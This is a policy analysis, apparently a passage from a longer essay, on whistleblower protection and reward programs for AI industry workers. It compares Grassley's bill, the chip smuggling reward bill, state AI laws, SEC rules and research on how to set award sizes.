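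A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say it shares some strengths with Grassley's bill, such as the reasonable-belief standard and the ban on forced arbitration, but they consider his the strongest proposal. In July, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier AI developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

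Federal duties like these would strengthen Grassley's bill. Its legal-violation clause covers only federal law, so an employee who reports that a company skipped a state-required audit would have to argue that the lapse was also dangerous. If Congress required the audit, reporting the violation would be enough.

### The chip smuggling bill

Congress has been more willing to pay for tips about AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. On May 20, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill from Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, to reward people who report violations. According to the bill, rewards "can significantly enhance enforcement efforts."

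*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, describes the program as modeled on the SEC's. The final text, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), keeps the SEC's percentages but differs in many other ways.

| | SEC program | Chip smuggling bill |
|---|---|---|
| Award | Mandatory, 10–30% of sanctions collected | Discretionary, 10–30% of the fine collected |
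| Smallest eligible case | Sanctions above $1 million | No minimum |
| Anonymous tips | Only through a lawyer | With or without a lawyer |
| First review of a tip | No deadline | Within 60 days |
| Updates to the whistleblower | None required | At least every 90 days |
| Ban on repeat filers | After three frivolous award claims | After multiple tips that were not credible |

The most important change is that the Secretary of Commerce "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC must. Someone who meets every condition could still get nothing, and the bill provides no appeal. Grassley's 2006 reform removed this kind of uncertainty from large IRS cases. Any award the department does pay must be at least 10 percent.

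Other changes seem to draw on experience with the older programs. If the department finds a tip credible, it must open a formal investigation within the same 60 days. It can also ban people just for sending bad tips. Fines from cases that whistleblowers started or made possible would go into a fund for awards and tip review, and any money the program doesn't need would go to the Treasury. Until the first fines arrive, the bureau would have to run the program from its existing budget.

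Awards could be very large. Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Federal law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export, so a $100 million shipment could in theory lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20–60 million. But smugglers often work through foreign shell companies, and the department may not be able to collect much from them. The bill bases awards only on fines, so a whistleblower would get nothing if agents seized the chips but collected no fine.

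The bill also copies the SEC's exclusion of compliance staff from awards, with an exception for preventing "significant financial harm." That exception made sense for investor fraud, but chip smuggling mainly harms national security. A compliance officer who discovered a shipment bound for a Chinese military laboratory might have to report it internally and wait 120 days to qualify for an award, and the chips would probably arrive before then.

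The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a companion bill 43 to 1 on April 22, according to *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page on the legislation tracker wtfvote.us. After the Senate vote, the measure still needed the full House's approval. It isn't among the three chip bills Faisal lists as additions to the defense package, though negotiators could still have included it elsewhere.

### State laws

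California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first state law with whistleblower protections specifically for employees of frontier AI developers. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on how the company is handling their report.

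Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill because its danger standard has no such threshold. The bill also covers more people. SB 53's special protections don't cover an engineer at a California AI company who has no safety duties but happens to find a dangerous flaw, although the state's general whistleblower law would still cover a report of illegal conduct.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but the state's labor law protects AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois's general whistleblower law has had a similar provision since 2025. Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors may find some problems that otherwise only an employee would reveal.

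None of these states pays whistleblowers for information, but their laws impose duties that a company can violate. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small compared with the penalties that fund awards in the reward programs. At the SEC's rates, a $1 million fine would earn a whistleblower $100,000–300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo was prepared to lose.

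### When the SEC can already pay

An AI worker can already earn an SEC award if their information shows that a company misled investors. The company can be private, because the rules against securities fraud also apply when private companies sell shares. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model before release to see whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but an employee knows that it skipped the tests. The employee could receive an award for reporting this to the SEC if a reasonable investor would have considered it important and the SEC's sanctions exceed $1 million.

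In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, similarly filed complaints with the SEC alleging that the company had misled investors about the harm its products did.

The SEC has already punished companies for false claims about AI, although these cases have mostly involved exaggerating what the AI could do. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not, which was too little for a whistleblower award. In 2025, the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that human workers were making.

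However, this route depends on what the company told investors, not on how dangerous its AI is. A company that warns investors in detail that its models could help criminals has probably not deceived them about that risk, even if it does nothing to reduce it. An employee who reported that risk to the SEC would then have no claim to a reward.

The SEC also has a rule against the kind of agreement that OpenAI used. Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. An agreement can break the rule even if the company never enforces it. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, without finding that KBR had silenced anyone. In fiscal 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of these cases, including one with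 an $18 million penalty.

A 2023 case against Monolith Resources, an energy company, is closer to the complaint about OpenAI. Monolith was privately held, and its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. The company paid $225,000 to settle.

Grassley's bill would make such waivers unenforceable but would not penalize a company for writing them. Sayidali and colleagues see this as a serious gap because employees often don't know that an agreement is unenforceable. They cite a Government Accountability Office report which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting anyway. They want Congress to give AI workers an equivalent of Rule 21F-17. The existing rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so an agreement could comply with it and still discourage an employee from telling another agency about a dangerous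 model.

Violating Rule 21F-17 is itself a securities violation, so someone who reports an illegal exit agreement can in principle earn an award for that alone. Most penalties have been too small to qualify, but the $18 million case was well above the threshold.

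## Should AI disclosures be rewarded, and how could a reward be set?

There is a good case for paying AI workers who report wrongdoing, because they can lose millions of dollars and the legal remedies for retaliation are slow and incomplete. But the IRS and SEC programs pay a share of the money the government collects, and many of the dangers that worry AI workers would not lead to a fine. Rewarding reports of those dangers would require another source of money and a way to decide which reports deserve a reward.

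### What an AI worker stands to lose

According to self-reported data in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000–317,000 in equity a year, so someone who stays several years can have a great deal to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake when he left OpenAI.

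Anti-retaliation protection is meant to make up for such losses, but it can take years. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. The Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint, and three more years passed before he gave a deposition. He killed himself on the third day of the deposition. Grassley's AI bill would use the same procedure, though workers could take a stalled case to court.

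Protection also works best against obvious retaliation, such as a firing. One AI employee whom Wilson and colleagues quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences." An engineer who stops getting interesting projects, or whom other AI companies quietly decline to hire, may have few grounds to sue. A reward would help that person without their having to prove retaliation. Grassley has made a similar argument for large SEC awards, quoting the SEC's inspector general as saying they may "mitigate the cost of professional and social sanctions," according to National Law Review's *Will the SEC's Proposed Whistleblower Rules Undermine the Deterrent Effect*.

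### How large would a reward have to be?

In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2018), Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, models the smallest reward that would deter a violation. In his model, that reward depends on how much the violator gains by breaking the law, how much the whistleblower loses by reporting, and how likely a report is to succeed. He found that the IRS and SEC rules for setting awards include none of these factors.

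A worker who expects to lose $2 million by reporting, and who has a 25 percent chance of an award, would need an $8 million award to break even. At the SEC's top rate of 30 percent, the government would have to collect about $27 million to pay that much. The award needed would be smaller for a worker with a strong sense of duty and larger if the worker faced a ten-year wait like the IRS's.

Two people could therefore deserve different rewards for the same information. A contractor paid by the hour may need much less than a senior engineer with a large block of shares. A bigger reward may also be necessary when false reports often succeed, because a company that expects to pay fines whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it.

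*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites Givati's work for the view that the best reward rises with both the violator's gain and the whistleblower's personal cost. Beri and Baker expect both to be unusually high in AI. But Givati's earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), found that the best reward does not always rise with personal cost. This may be because a reward large enough to persuade a very reluctant witness would also tempt more people to lie.

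Beri and Baker also require the reward to be smaller than the sanction. If a $10 million fine earned a $12 million reward, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, report it and share the extra $2 million.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Ethan Beri, of the University of Oxford, and Mauricio Baker, of the research organization RAND, studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case and gave ranges where they could not establish the facts.

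| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered career harm | 43–57% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

Most of the people with a financial motive had other motives too. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, may have acted for money alone.

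Most of these people had no reward to hope for, so their cases don't show that money matters little. Beri and Baker count only four who used an official process that could have paid them. That count may be too high, because one of the four, Barnett, filed a retaliation complaint, which could not have paid him for his information. The other three used the False Claims Act, and two of them succeeded.

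Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that pays a percentage of sanctions, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent. Their 30 cases support this only weakly. Everyone they studied came forward, and although they tried to compare these people with colleagues who had kept quiet, they had little information about those colleagues. All 30 people also became well known, so the cases leave out most people who report anonymously to an agency and collect an award, and who may care more about money.

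Better support comes from research that Beri and Baker cite. For example, a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier found that rewards made people in experiments more likely to report wrongdoing. The research on qui tam suits also suggests that larger rewards bring in more good cases.

Rewards don't necessarily attract people who care only about money. In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello published a study of 26 people who had filed qui tam suits against drug companies. Beri and Baker report that these people's main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although the law entitled them to a share of any recovery. People may prefer to give noble reasons for a lawsuit that could make them rich, but half of this group also reported stress-related health problems from the experience, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

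There is little research on AI whistleblowing. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for the AI industry, Henry Wu's "AI Whistleblowers" (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Kokotajlo spoke out without a reward, but nobody knows how many of his colleagues shared his worries and decided they couldn't afford to speak out.

### When there is no fine to share

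LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues for protecting employees who report dangers even when their employer has broken no law. Its example is a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that users can easily get around the safeguards and obtain expert help in making a biological weapon. An SEC-style award for reporting this would be zero, because the award is 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and there would be no penalties.

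The rewards are small even if the company has broken a state AI law. A $1 million state penalty could earn a whistleblower $100,000–300,000, which is at best about what the median Anthropic engineer receives in equity each year. For a reward to match Kokotajlo's $2 million, the state would have to collect between $6.7 million and $20 million.

Chip export cases could involve much larger sums. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) reportedly made enough components for Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, to build more than a million AI processors. US authorities learned of this only after the research firm TechInsights examined a Huawei chip and alerted TSMC. Grunewald (2025) estimated in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* that an insider could have earned more than $150 million for reporting it, even if half the chips had already been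 made. That is consistent with a 30 percent share of half the $1 billion fine that Reuters reported TSMC might face.

An award of $150 million is 500 times the $300,000 maximum that a $1 million state penalty could produce at the same rate. The gap exists because export fines can rise with the value of the goods, while state AI penalties have fixed caps. It doesn't reflect how harmful selling chips to Huawei is compared with hiding a dangerous test result.

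The United States has reward programs outside finance. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) mentions one for motor vehicle safety, which is a closer parallel to AI danger than tax fraud. But carmakers have a legal duty to report and fix safety defects, and the government can fine them if they don't. AI developers would need to have similar duties before a reward program could pay AI whistleblowers in the same way.

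### Would rewards attract bad reports?

Some people will lie or exaggerate to get a reward. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed, since agencies already throw out thousands of useless ones. Grunewald points out that SEC whistleblowers must swear that their information is true. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, an economic model, supports large rewards only if there are tough penalties for fraudulent reports and courts are accurate enough to tell them from true ones.

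These answers are more convincing for fraud than for AI danger. The IRS can check a claim about hidden income against bank records, but a claim that a model could cause a disaster is partly a forecast, which an honest expert can get wrong. It would be safer to pay for facts that an agency can verify, such as a test result that the company concealed. The agency would also need staff who understand the tests. Ganz and Koch recommend such expertise for any agency that receives AI reports, whether or not it pays for them.

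People might also conspire to stage a violation and collect the reward. Grunewald answers that they would lose money, because a $10 million penalty would bring the whistleblower only $1–3 million. An employee could still profit by tricking an employer into breaking the law, but he found no case of this in other successful programs. Conspirators lose money only if the penalty exceeds the reward. If Congress paid fixed sums for danger disclosures that led to no fine, a dishonest tester could fake an alarming result with no penalty to offset the reward, so the agency would have to reproduce the result before paying.

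Payment might also weaken the moral motives that Beri and Baker found in nearly all their cases, an effect known as crowding out. Wallmeier's review found conflicting experimental evidence for this effect. Beri and Baker reasonably conclude that the benefits of rewards still seem to outweigh the drawbacks. But a small payment might be the worst choice, because it would cover little of an engineer's loss and still let the company say that the engineer came forward for the money.

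### Would people report later, or stop telling their employers?

AI companies can often fix a dangerous model faster than a government can, so rewards that led employees to bypass internal reporting would be a serious problem. Iwasaki (2025) modeled the choice between internal and outside reporting and found that internal reporting rises at first as the outside reward grows, then falls, eventually to zero. An employee who reports a planned offense internally may prevent it. The employee gives up the reward but avoids the personal harm that would follow if the offense went ahead, so reporting internally is worthwhile until the reward becomes too large.

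Rewards may also change how managers behave. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager finds a safety flaw and must decide whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. If the reward is too large, the manager has a reason to keep the flaw secret. At an AI company, fewer people could then see the results of dangerous-capability tests. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list financial rewards among ways to encourage whistleblowing, but doubt that such incentives would overcome a major effort to divide up information and keep employees loyal.

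The SEC's rewards have not stopped people from reporting to their employers. In fiscal 2021, three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers had tried internal channels first, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The SEC's rules encourage internal reports by giving credit for them, and an AI program could copy those rules.

Percentage awards also give people a reason to delay reporting, because a larger violation can bring a larger fine. In Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*, Iwasaki replies that people who care about others should report internally at once to prevent further harm, even if they risk losing the reward. This doesn't address the main concern, which is people motivated mostly by the money. The SEC's power to cut awards for unreasonable delay is a better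 answer, but it may not be enough in AI, where a company could release a dangerous model during a delay of only a few weeks.

### Secrets and violators abroad

A careless disclosure could itself do harm. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees, and could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. To prevent this, it prefers that disclosures go through a confidential government channel. Wilson and colleagues add that an employee can often report a worrying test result without revealing how the company built the model.

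Rewards may help here, since an agency can pay only for information that reaches it, which gives employees a reason to go to the government instead of the press. But they may also tempt people to copy more than they need. For international inspections, Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance that whistleblowers could describe a violation but not transfer models, data or code. A domestic program could set similar limits.

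The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law. Congress would need to extend the immunity to these reports before offering money for them, or it would be encouraging people to take a legal risk.

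Grunewald considers foreign violators the hardest problem for a chip program. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where the US can't easily fine them, and they often couldn't pay large fines anyway. But he notes that many other companies in the chip trade, such as TSMC, are large and do business in the United States. The same would be true of the leading American AI developers. A reward program could do much less about a Chinese developer with no US assets, though a tip might still be useful. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS.

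### Four possible designs

The examples below assume a $1 million fine for the first design. For the last two, they assume that the median Anthropic engineer is fired illegally, spends a year out of work and wins double back pay.

| Design | What triggers payment | Example | Covers dangers that break no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fines | Government collects a fine | $100,000–300,000 | No |
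| Fixed sum | An event chosen in advance | $10,000–30,000 in the federal fraud program | Only with a suitable trigger |
| Protection including equity | Worker proves retaliation | About $1.1 million | Yes |
| Protection excluding equity | Worker proves retaliation | About $480,000–620,000 | Yes |

Beri and Baker favor paying whistleblowers a share of fines. For this to work in AI, lawmakers would have to define violations clearly, such as hiding a required test result, and set much higher penalties. For a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 1 percent of revenue would be $50 million, enough for an award of $5–15 million. Beri and Baker suggest expanding such a program gradually, because very high fines and rewards could make companies resist other rules, such as audits.

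An AI reward program would also be hard to finance from fines at first. Grunewald thinks a chip program could fund itself because the Commerce Department's export enforcers already collect a median of $13 million a year in penalties. A new AI office would probably start with no such income.

Fixed sums would avoid the long wait for collection. On October 20, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000–30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges for health care fraud or fraud against various government programs. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) does not require a large fine or forfeiture, and whistleblowers can still qualify for a bigger reward later.

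*Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program* (Superville, 2026) reports that the program has $25 million. That is enough for at least 833 payments of up to $30,000, but $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. President Trump also described different terms, saying that whistleblowers would get 1 percent of the fraud they reported, with no limit, and that he would decide who deserved it (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers*, 2026). Workers who would risk their careers by reporting need to know the terms in advance.

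Congress could appropriate money for a similar AI fund with larger payments. The fund could pay when an agency confirms that the danger was real or orders a fix, rather than when prosecutors bring criminal charges. Neither Beri and Baker nor Ganz and Koch propose this. A $25 million fund could make 12 payments of $2 million. Officials would have to judge which dangers were serious enough to reward, and an independent appeal would help protect whistleblowers whose reports embarrassed the government.

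Ganz and Koch focus on making retaliation expensive. They want the law to explicitly list equity among the losses a worker can recover, and ideally to double back pay. As the table shows, leaving out equity could cut the engineer's compensation roughly in half. Courts would still have to value shares in private companies, whose price can change greatly between the firing and the judgment. Ganz and Koch also want fines for retaliation to be proportional to the company's revenue and, ideally, to go to the worker.

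Wilson and colleagues call for protection from retaliation without rewards, as Grassley's bill does. This fits what AI workers asked for in their 2024 open letter, and it can cover disclosures about danger without anyone having to put a dollar value on the danger. But protection compensates only people who can prove retaliation. An engineer who resigns in protest, gives up unvested shares and then warns the government would usually get no compensation for the shares.
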